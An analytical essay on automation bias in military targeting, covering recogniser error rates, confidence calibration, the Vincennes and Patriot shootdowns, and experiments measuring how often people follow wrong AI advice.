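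Camouflage makes a recogniser miss more targets, while decoys make it raise more false alarms. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. If camouflage cut the invented recogniser's hit rate from 90% to 45%, only 16% of its alerts would be right, and it would miss 110 of the 200 enemy vehicles instead of 20. If decoys doubled the false-alarm rate instead, the share of right alerts would also be 16%, but the recogniser would still miss only 20 vehicles. An analyst who notices only that the alerts have got worse can't tell which has happened, though if it is camouflage, she should also be searching outside the boxes for missed vehicles.

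### What a confidence score is worth

Software often attaches a confidence score to each label, which seems to spare the analyst the calculation. The scores are calibrated if about 90% of the labels marked "90%" are right, and about 60% of those marked "60%".

An experimental Air Force target recogniser was 90% confident but right only about 25% of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data. An officer who took the confidence score at face value would have believed the recogniser even if he required a score of at least 85%.

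A change in the base rate alone can produce an even larger error. Suppose that half the vehicles in the training data were the enemy's and that the scores were perfectly calibrated on that data. An enemy label at 90% then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. On a road where other vehicles outnumber the enemy's by 49 to 1, the odds for the same picture are 9 to 49, or about 16%. The software still distinguishes the vehicles as well as before, but its score is based on the training mix.

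Militaries can't rely on a machine's own confidence scores to decide how much to trust it. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, so averaging their confidence scores overstates their accuracy. It adds that data without known correct answers generally can't show how well a detector performs in a new setting, unless one makes further assumptions about that setting. Someone has to find out what a sample of the objects really were, which is hard when the objects are behind enemy lines.

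Recalibration helps with part of the problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that recalibration can correct detectors' confidence scores in fog while their accuracy still falls. An analyst then knows to trust the labels less, but she has no better labels. The same paper warns that a cut-off score chosen on data resembling the training set does not guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions.

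### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

The reviewer who caught 80% of false alerts must have had some way of catching them, perhaps a second camera angle, a patrol report or knowledge of the local harvest. Suppose instead that he sees only the infrared video that the recogniser used. An infrared satellite feed omits the colour of objects, according to Just Security, even when colour could show whether something is civilian or military. If farm trucks carrying irrigation pipes look like rocket launchers in infrared, they are likely to fool him too.

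If he now catches only 20% of the false alerts and still rejects 10% of the true ones, he approves 162 true alerts and 392 false ones, so 29% of his approvals are right. This is slightly worse than the 31% for the man who checked one alert in four but had independent information. More diligence won't help him much, because the video lacks the evidence he needs.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show the value of independent information. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, but a patient flagged by both, on separate evidence, has an 83.1% chance. If the doctor and the AI used the same X-ray and always agreed, the chance would stay at 6.5% after the second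 flag. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent would wrongly put it at 83.1%, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a model in which a person and an AI each hold some of the available clues. A person who combines the clues perfectly does at least as well as she or the AI would alone, and better than both unless the AI already has all of her clues. A person who counts shared clues twice can do worse than she would without help. When the overlap is large, a more capable AI can lower her accuracy because it gives her more evidence to double-count. Trusting the AI somewhat too little then partly protects her. So training that only raises officers' trust to match a system's accuracy could make their decisions worse if they also mistake the system's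 agreement with them for independent confirmation.

In this model, a clue is something a person or machine has picked up, so two observers of the same video can hold different clues. An analyst who notices crates of vegetables that the software ignored has added information. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that combining human and AI predictions can guarantee an improvement when their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that each tends to do well where the other does badly. A military choosing reviewers should therefore consider which of the software's mistakes they catch, as well as their overall accuracy.

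### Where the calculation fails

The threshold formula needs W and M in the same units, but there is no agreed unit for comparing a dead farmer, a destroyed rocket launcher and the soldiers its rockets might have killed. Small disagreements about W and M can decide a case. One officer thinks a wrong strike is as bad as a missed enemy and sets the threshold at 50%. Another thinks it is three times as bad and sets it at 75%. Given the careful reviewer's 62%, the first officer strikes and the second holds fire, though they agree on every fact about the truck.

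The consequences also extend beyond the strike. A wrong strike may turn a village against the army or strain an alliance, and a missed launcher may fire that night or not at all. An officer can choose W and M to justify what he already wanted to do, and the resulting percentage will look like a calculation. Writing the ratio down is still useful, because a superior can then challenge it. But the law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians, however large M is.

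The formula also offers only two choices, but an analyst can often ask for another drone pass. Waiting is worthwhile if the new evidence could change the decision and the truck is unlikely to disappear first. A missile crew can seldom wait for more evidence.

The base rate is often a guess. If 1% of the vehicles on the invented road were the enemy's instead of 2%, an alert would be right 15% of the time. If 4% were, it would be right 43% of the time. An enemy can change the base rate by moving at night or mixing with farm traffic, and the people relying on the alerts may not know it has changed.

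Even the error rates depend on someone establishing what each target was. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven flagged a vehicle that American analysts had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha, and a commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Anyone measuring Maven's accuracy would have to decide whether to believe him before counting that alert as right or wrong.

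## What happened when air-defence crews relied on automated systems?

Air-defence accidents are better documented than the strike near Barisha, partly because investigators soon knew what the missiles had hit. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and then an American one. Both weapon systems used computers that followed fixed rules, and both could fire without human approval, but in all three shootdowns a person made or approved the decision to fire.

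### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar to track many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Commanders had warned the ship that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas and might attack over the holiday weekend. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable that one operator checked.

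Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the data Aegis had recorded on tape with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft at 47 miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
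| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still code 6760 | An operator reports a code linked to F-14s; another tags the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its command that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The aircraft passes 20 miles and the captain holds fire |
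| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | The captain fires two missiles; several crew members later recall an altitude of about 7,800 feet |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The gunboats took up most of his attention. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

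The report that the airliner was an F-14 began with a device for querying transponders, the radios that answer with an aircraft's code. An operator had set it to search the area around Bandar Abbas, and it kept searching there unless he moved it by hand to follow the airliner. It picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s had been using. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis system never linked that code to the airliner. But after a crew member tagged the aircraft "F-14", the system's large screen displayed that guess to anyone who looked at it.

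That screen could not display altitude in real time; each console showed it as a number on a small readout. The sailor coordinating tactical information reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The air-warfare adviser passed this on to Rogers without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified.

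Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive the evidence against it. Some of the crew may simply have remembered the figure of 7,800 feet from the wrong moment. The airliner passed through that altitude twice, once while climbing between 06:51 and 06:52 and again as it fell after the missiles struck. That would not explain why the adviser heard reports of a descent before the launch.

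### Did Aegis identify the airliner correctly?

In a common account of this incident, the automated system was right and the crew overruled it. In the CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The report presents the case as an example of bias against automation.

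The U.S. Department of Defense investigation confirms that the airliner was climbing, but not that Aegis had identified it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The control tower had given the airliner code 6760, but Iranian military aircraft used the same kind of code and sometimes flew along commercial routes.

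Someone could therefore have inferred from Aegis's measurements that the aircraft was probably an airliner. One officer did when he saw it climbing slowly, and he called out. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system's data alone, he "might not have engaged".

The timeline also doesn't describe anyone who read a rising altitude and rejected it because it came from a computer. The adviser trusted his colleagues and didn't look, which is a failure to check rather than algorithm aversion. The F-14 report is closer to automation bias, since it began when an operator accepted a device's reply without making sure which aircraft had sent it.

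Another possibility is that the crew read correct data about the wrong aircraft. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a later reconstruction based on track numbers, the labels that a radar system gives to each new object. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. Aegis may then have automatically changed this to 4131, the number that the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. It may also have given 4474 to an American aircraft coming in to land on a distant carrier. Anyone who then asked for an update on 4474 would have heard about the American aircraft, which really was descending.

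Fogarty's timeline shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474 at 06:52, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though the airliner never flew much faster than 385. The similar speeds suggest that the crew may have confused the two tracks, but the operator who selected track 4474 was not the sailor who kept reporting the descent.

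The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact, assumed hostile, that was closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe had at first given the public the crew's version, describing a fast plane diving outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that the plane was climbing inside the corridor.

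The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He considered previous flights, how close the aircraft would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a ship, and the aircraft's lack of radar emissions. Two of his crew had taken it for a regular pilgrim flight and recalled telling an officer, who did not remember this. The captain's judgement counts somewhat against Crowe's view that a prudent commander had to fire. But the Sides was 18 miles from the Vincennes and not in a gun battle, and the plane was not heading for it.

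### The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

The Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, had the job of stopping ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed its performance. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army claimed nine successes in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

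Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were in operation. The board estimated that this gave the units millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

The public records of the Patriot shootdowns are less detailed than the second-by-second tapes from the Vincennes. The board noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but the main sequence of events is known.

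The first shootdown happened on the night of 22 to 23 March, when a Royal Air Force Tornado flew within range of a Patriot battery whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Brookings reports that the battery's crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado should have identified itself through a coded exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), but either its transponder or the battery's receiver failed. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the British inquiry, which Ding quotes, and they fired, killing both airmen.

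Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. By then, pilots feared the Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

About a week after that, a Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved, and the pilot was killed. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings cites, found that the operator did so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". One technical explanation, reported by Ding, is that several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. If that is what happened, the error was already in the radar picture, and a second look at the same screen might not have exposed it.

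Ding calculates that friendly-fire incidents made up 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot was the target. Patriots themselves fired at 11 targets, two of which (18%) were friendly.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack but did not suit this war.

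The Tornado's crew died partly because the last two of these shortfalls reinforced each other. An operator who doubted the label "anti-radiation missile" needed contrary evidence, such as an IFF reply or a call from headquarters. With neither, he was in the same position as the reviewer who sees only the video that the machine used. He did have one reason for doubt that was not on the screen, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. But holding fire for that reason meant risking his battery, and he had to decide within a minute.

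### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the two weapons because their crews had nearly the same choices. Operators could identify aircraft themselves or leave that to the software. They could also have the software pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless a person stopped it.

The Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for decisions. Critics said the Army's training taught "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement. Kahn and colleagues add that the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

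The Patriot's record was worse than its reputation. Ding describes how, late in that war, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The software's timing drifted when it ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long.

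The Navy tended to rely on people. Several trained sailors helped identify each aircraft, and could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises having other aircraft look at the contact. It adds that if time is short and no correct reply has come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

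The manual was published three years after the Vincennes fired, so it is weak evidence of what the ship's crew had learned. But it illustrates a problem with scepticism as a safeguard. A crew that doubts its equipment still needs a rule for what to do when it can't find out more, and the manual's rule favoured firing. Distrusting a machine that fails to confirm that an aircraft is friendly doesn't make a crew slower to shoot.

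The comparison can't establish how much either service's policy contributed, because the accidents were few and 15 years apart, and the Patriots were defending against ballistic missiles while the Vincennes was fighting a surface battle. Some of the 2003 Patriot incidents are more informative. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system was running in semi-automatic mode in these cases, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The Army's preference for automatic fire can't fully explain these incidents, because the operators could have rejected the system's identification but accepted it.

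### Poorly trained crews or badly developed software?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and helped the Army study the 2003 incidents. He is associated with the view, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

The argument builds on Bainbridge's account of operators left to monitor a machine and step in when it fails. In a 2017 report quoted by Brookings, Hawley wrote that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring. To step in, operators must know what a wrong classification looks like and have some practice in disagreeing with one. If they have only been drilled to respond quickly to what the screen shows, they have neither. They still have the authority to refuse but no grounds for using it, so the battery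 fires at whatever the software selects.

Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Its users get a say only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays turn out confusing, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and faults found in testing go unfixed.

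Ding contrasts this with two older theories. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with no slack between steps, and the other that a disciplined, experienced organisation can prevent them. He objects that both begin their explanations after the system has reached the crew.

The account of the Vincennes relies mainly on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis. In the mid-1970s, Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without that, operators had to work it out during combat by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. He lost the argument, and says he screamed at his boss over it. His managers had some good reasons for refusing. Space on the display was limited, operators already had a lot to read, and the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe says that the Navy reviewed the specification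 in one meeting of a few hours, and that the senior officers who advised RCA had never operated such systems.

Jaffe was speaking decades later about a quarrel in which events seemed to prove him right. But he has support from the other side, because Crowe's 1988 endorsement recommended that the Navy look for a way to put the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the findings, he announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

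One way to weigh the two explanations is to ask whether a well-trained crew could have caught each error in the time available.

The Tornado case supports Ding's view. The crew had a minute to decide, with no IFF reply and no link to the wider air picture. Testers had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected this or included it in operator training. A warning in training might have made the crew hesitate, but it would not have shown them whether the object was an aircraft or a missile.

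The F/A-18 case is better evidence for Hawley's argument, since the operator apparently had information that he did not examine. The evidence is weaker if the radars' ghost tracks looked convincingly like a missile, because the operator might then have given the same approval even after careful scrutiny.

The altitude error on the Vincennes may have been a problem of design rather than a failure of the crew, even though the adviser's own console showed the correct altitude. If the track-number reconstruction is correct, a crew member who checked track 4474 would have read a falling altitude. Jaffe's indicator would then have made things worse by appearing to confirm that the aircraft was descending, but an alert that the track number had changed would have helped. The mistaken F-14 code also points to design, since the operator had to remember to move the search area by hand during a battle.

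Ding's general theory is harder to assess than his individual findings because three of his four cases are accidents, and he does not examine systems that contractors developed in the same way and that worked. The same process produced both the Patriot that shot down the Tornado and the Patriots that stopped nine missiles. His contrasting case is a US Air Force planning tool whose developers worked closely with its users and repaired it within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. However, scheduling flights is a different problem from deciding within a minute whether to fire at an aircraft.

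Hawley disputes little of this. In an interview that Ding draws on, he recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' shortcomings to earlier decisions by concept developers, software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. An Army project begun to study whether Patriot operators were vigilant enough ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

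So the two explanations mostly describe different stages of one sequence. The developers left the crews to handle the software's mistakes, and the Army then trained the crews to trust the software. Ding and Hawley would differ over what to change first. Ding thinks that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had, which is convincing for the Tornado but less so for an operator who approved a recommendation without looking.

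### What carries over to machine learning

Ding argues that the military will buy AI as software, through the same contractors and procurement offices, and that it will inherit their problems. Much of what went wrong in 1988 and 2003 did not depend on how the computer reached its answer. A learned classifier could also be used in a war it was not designed for, by a crew cut off from other information. If it works from images or radar returns, it may fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on, much as the Patriot failed in a war without the heavy missile attacks the Army had set it up for. Maven's loss of accuracy outside the desert was a failure of this kind.

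Faults are harder to describe in a learned system than in one that follows written rules, as the Patriot did. Testers could say that the Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. An engineer could then have looked for the rule responsible, and a trainer could have warned crews, but neither happened. Testers of a learned classifier may find a hundred aircraft that it misidentifies without discovering what those aircraft have in common. They can report an error rate, but they can tell operators less about when to distrust the classifier.

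Learned classifiers also make checking harder. An Aegis operator who wondered whether the aircraft was descending could read its altitude, and Fogarty could later use the tapes to prove that the reading had been right. If a learned classifier had labelled the aircraft "fighter", the tapes would preserve the radar signal and the label, but investigators might still be unable to explain why the signal led to that label.

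A learned system, unlike Aegis, might suggest the type of aircraft. A crew could then ignore a correct identification, as the Vincennes crew is inaccurately said to have done. With such a system, Rogers would have had to weigh a label reading "airliner" against a shouting sailor and an adviser he trusted. The 1988 evidence does not show which he would have believed, because no machine gave him that advice.

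Ding's preferred remedy is to revise systems often, using feedback from users. This suits machine learning in one respect, because developers can retrain a model on the errors that crews report. But crews learn how a system behaves by using it, and each new version can make that knowledge out of date. Kahn and colleagues give an example of the possible consequences from aviation. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

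## How often do people follow wrong AI advice in experiments?

Published experiments report rates of following wrong AI advice that range from about 4% to about 80%. Differences between people and tasks explain some of that range, but much of it comes from what each team counted as following and which cases it included in the denominator. Experimenters can measure these rates because they decide which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow or reject it. Accident reports can't provide such a rate, because nobody records the times an operator rejected a machine's wrong identification.

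### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first completed five untimed practice rounds, learning after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

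After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether it was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it would have agreed with their first answer about half the time, giving them no reason to change. If they hardly ever changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in roughly 46% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

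When the adviser was an AI, how often people changed their answers depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background using a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, and experts know where it fails.

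The top of this curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also measures willingness to change an answer, which includes changing a wrong answer on good advice, so it doesn't show who was misled most often. Another result is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

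### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course and offered a tiny course bonus for finishing the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In one experiment, cadets changed their answers to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These figures cover only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. A statistical model that adjusted for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

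The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they have a different denominator. The unadjusted rates are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The model used only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, their 20 errors are about 8% of those 258 rounds. The same calculation gives 18% for civilians, so the adjustment itself changed the rates very little.

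These rates still include rounds in which wrong advice could not mislead participants because their first answer was already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. These estimates are rough, and the cadets' true figure is probably somewhat higher because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones.

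Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Their counts don't support that conclusion. They coded a participant as rejecting right advice whenever she kept her first answer, even if that answer was right and the AI had agreed with it. The AI should have given cadets right advice in about 258 rounds, and they "rejected" it in 229. Even if the cadets had been guessing, only about 129 of their first answers in those rounds would have been wrong, so in at least 100 of the 229 cases the cadet and the AI probably agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

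### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets followed wrong advice less often because of their military education and exposure to AI, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can see that the wing tips are the wrong shape have more reason to keep their answer than people who are guessing. In the nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

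The gap between cadets and civilians remains when the statistical model accounts for practice scores, which showed no clear effect. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and skill has two opposite effects on the error count. More skilled people have more right answers that bad advice could lead them to change, but also more reason to keep those answers. If these effects roughly cancel out, skill could matter without practice scores showing a clear effect.

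Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice either, although the cadets averaged 0.41 on the background index and the civilians 0.25. If training helped, the reason may have been something other than knowledge of AI, such as practice making decisions under pressure. However, the model included only a straight-line relationship, so a curve like the one in the earlier survey could have gone undetected.

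The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The study is about willingness to believe an AI, and three years of using chatbots and seeing their mistakes could have changed that for anyone. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. That is a fair point about the task, but it does not rule out a change in trust. The cadets were also Americans at a selective academy and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men.

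One result does fit the training explanation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups. Someone with calibrated trust who had only the description to go on would also follow the tested adviser more often. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it didn't help the cadets.

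A stronger test would give the training to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also did not test omission errors, since no participant had to notice something the AI had missed. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about both omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors, so the cadets' low rate of commission errors is weak evidence about their rate of omission errors.

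### A robot's random advice on drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had shown. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

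The robot disagreed with participants at random in half the trials. When it agreed, participants kept their answers 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. When deciding whether to fire, they went against their own first identification in 61.9% of the trials where the robot disagreed.

The 58.3% includes reversals that corrected a mistake. Let x be the share of right first answers that participants gave up and y the share of wrong ones they corrected. If first answers were right 72.1% of the time whether or not the robot disagreed, then:

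0.721x + 0.279y = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − x) + 0.279y = 0.538 (right answers at the end)

Solving these gives x = 0.53 and y = 0.72, so participants followed the robot in about 53% of the disagreements in which it was wrong and 72% of those in which it was right. They therefore used some judgement, but because most of their first answers had been right, they ended up with fewer right answers after following the robot.

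It is harder to say whether the participants who reversed their answers were unreasonable. The robot told them that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and nobody told them which of their earlier answers had been correct. They had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers, and they were no more confident after reversing. Someone who can't remember a symbol may sensibly defer to a machine they expect to remember it better, and participants who thought the robot more intelligent did reverse more often. Their mistake was to expect so much of the robot without evidence that it was accurate.

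The robot's physical presence made no difference. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with, and trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. Both experiments compared robots only with other robots, so they can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

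### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The highest rates come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School study in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave right answers in some trials and wrong ones in others.

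Participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. In the first of the three experiments, participants who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers and more than 90% of its right ones, Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

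Wrong advice reduced accuracy by much less than you would expect from those rates. People without the chatbot got about 46% of answers right, compared with about 31% for people whose chatbot was wrong, a drop of about 15 percentage points. The drop was limited because participants used the chat in just over half of trials, and many who followed the wrong advice would have been wrong anyway. Those who opened the chat may also have been the least sure of the answer, in which case the 80% figure would be too high for people in general.

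When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71%. On these figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 38% of the time would have improved the average score. But participants also became more confident, even when the chatbot had misled them.

### Tests on military personnel

By contrast, the largest test so far on military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on an algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The finding is taken from the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

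*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias and that legal scholars have too readily assumed officers will rubber-stamp what a machine proposes. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

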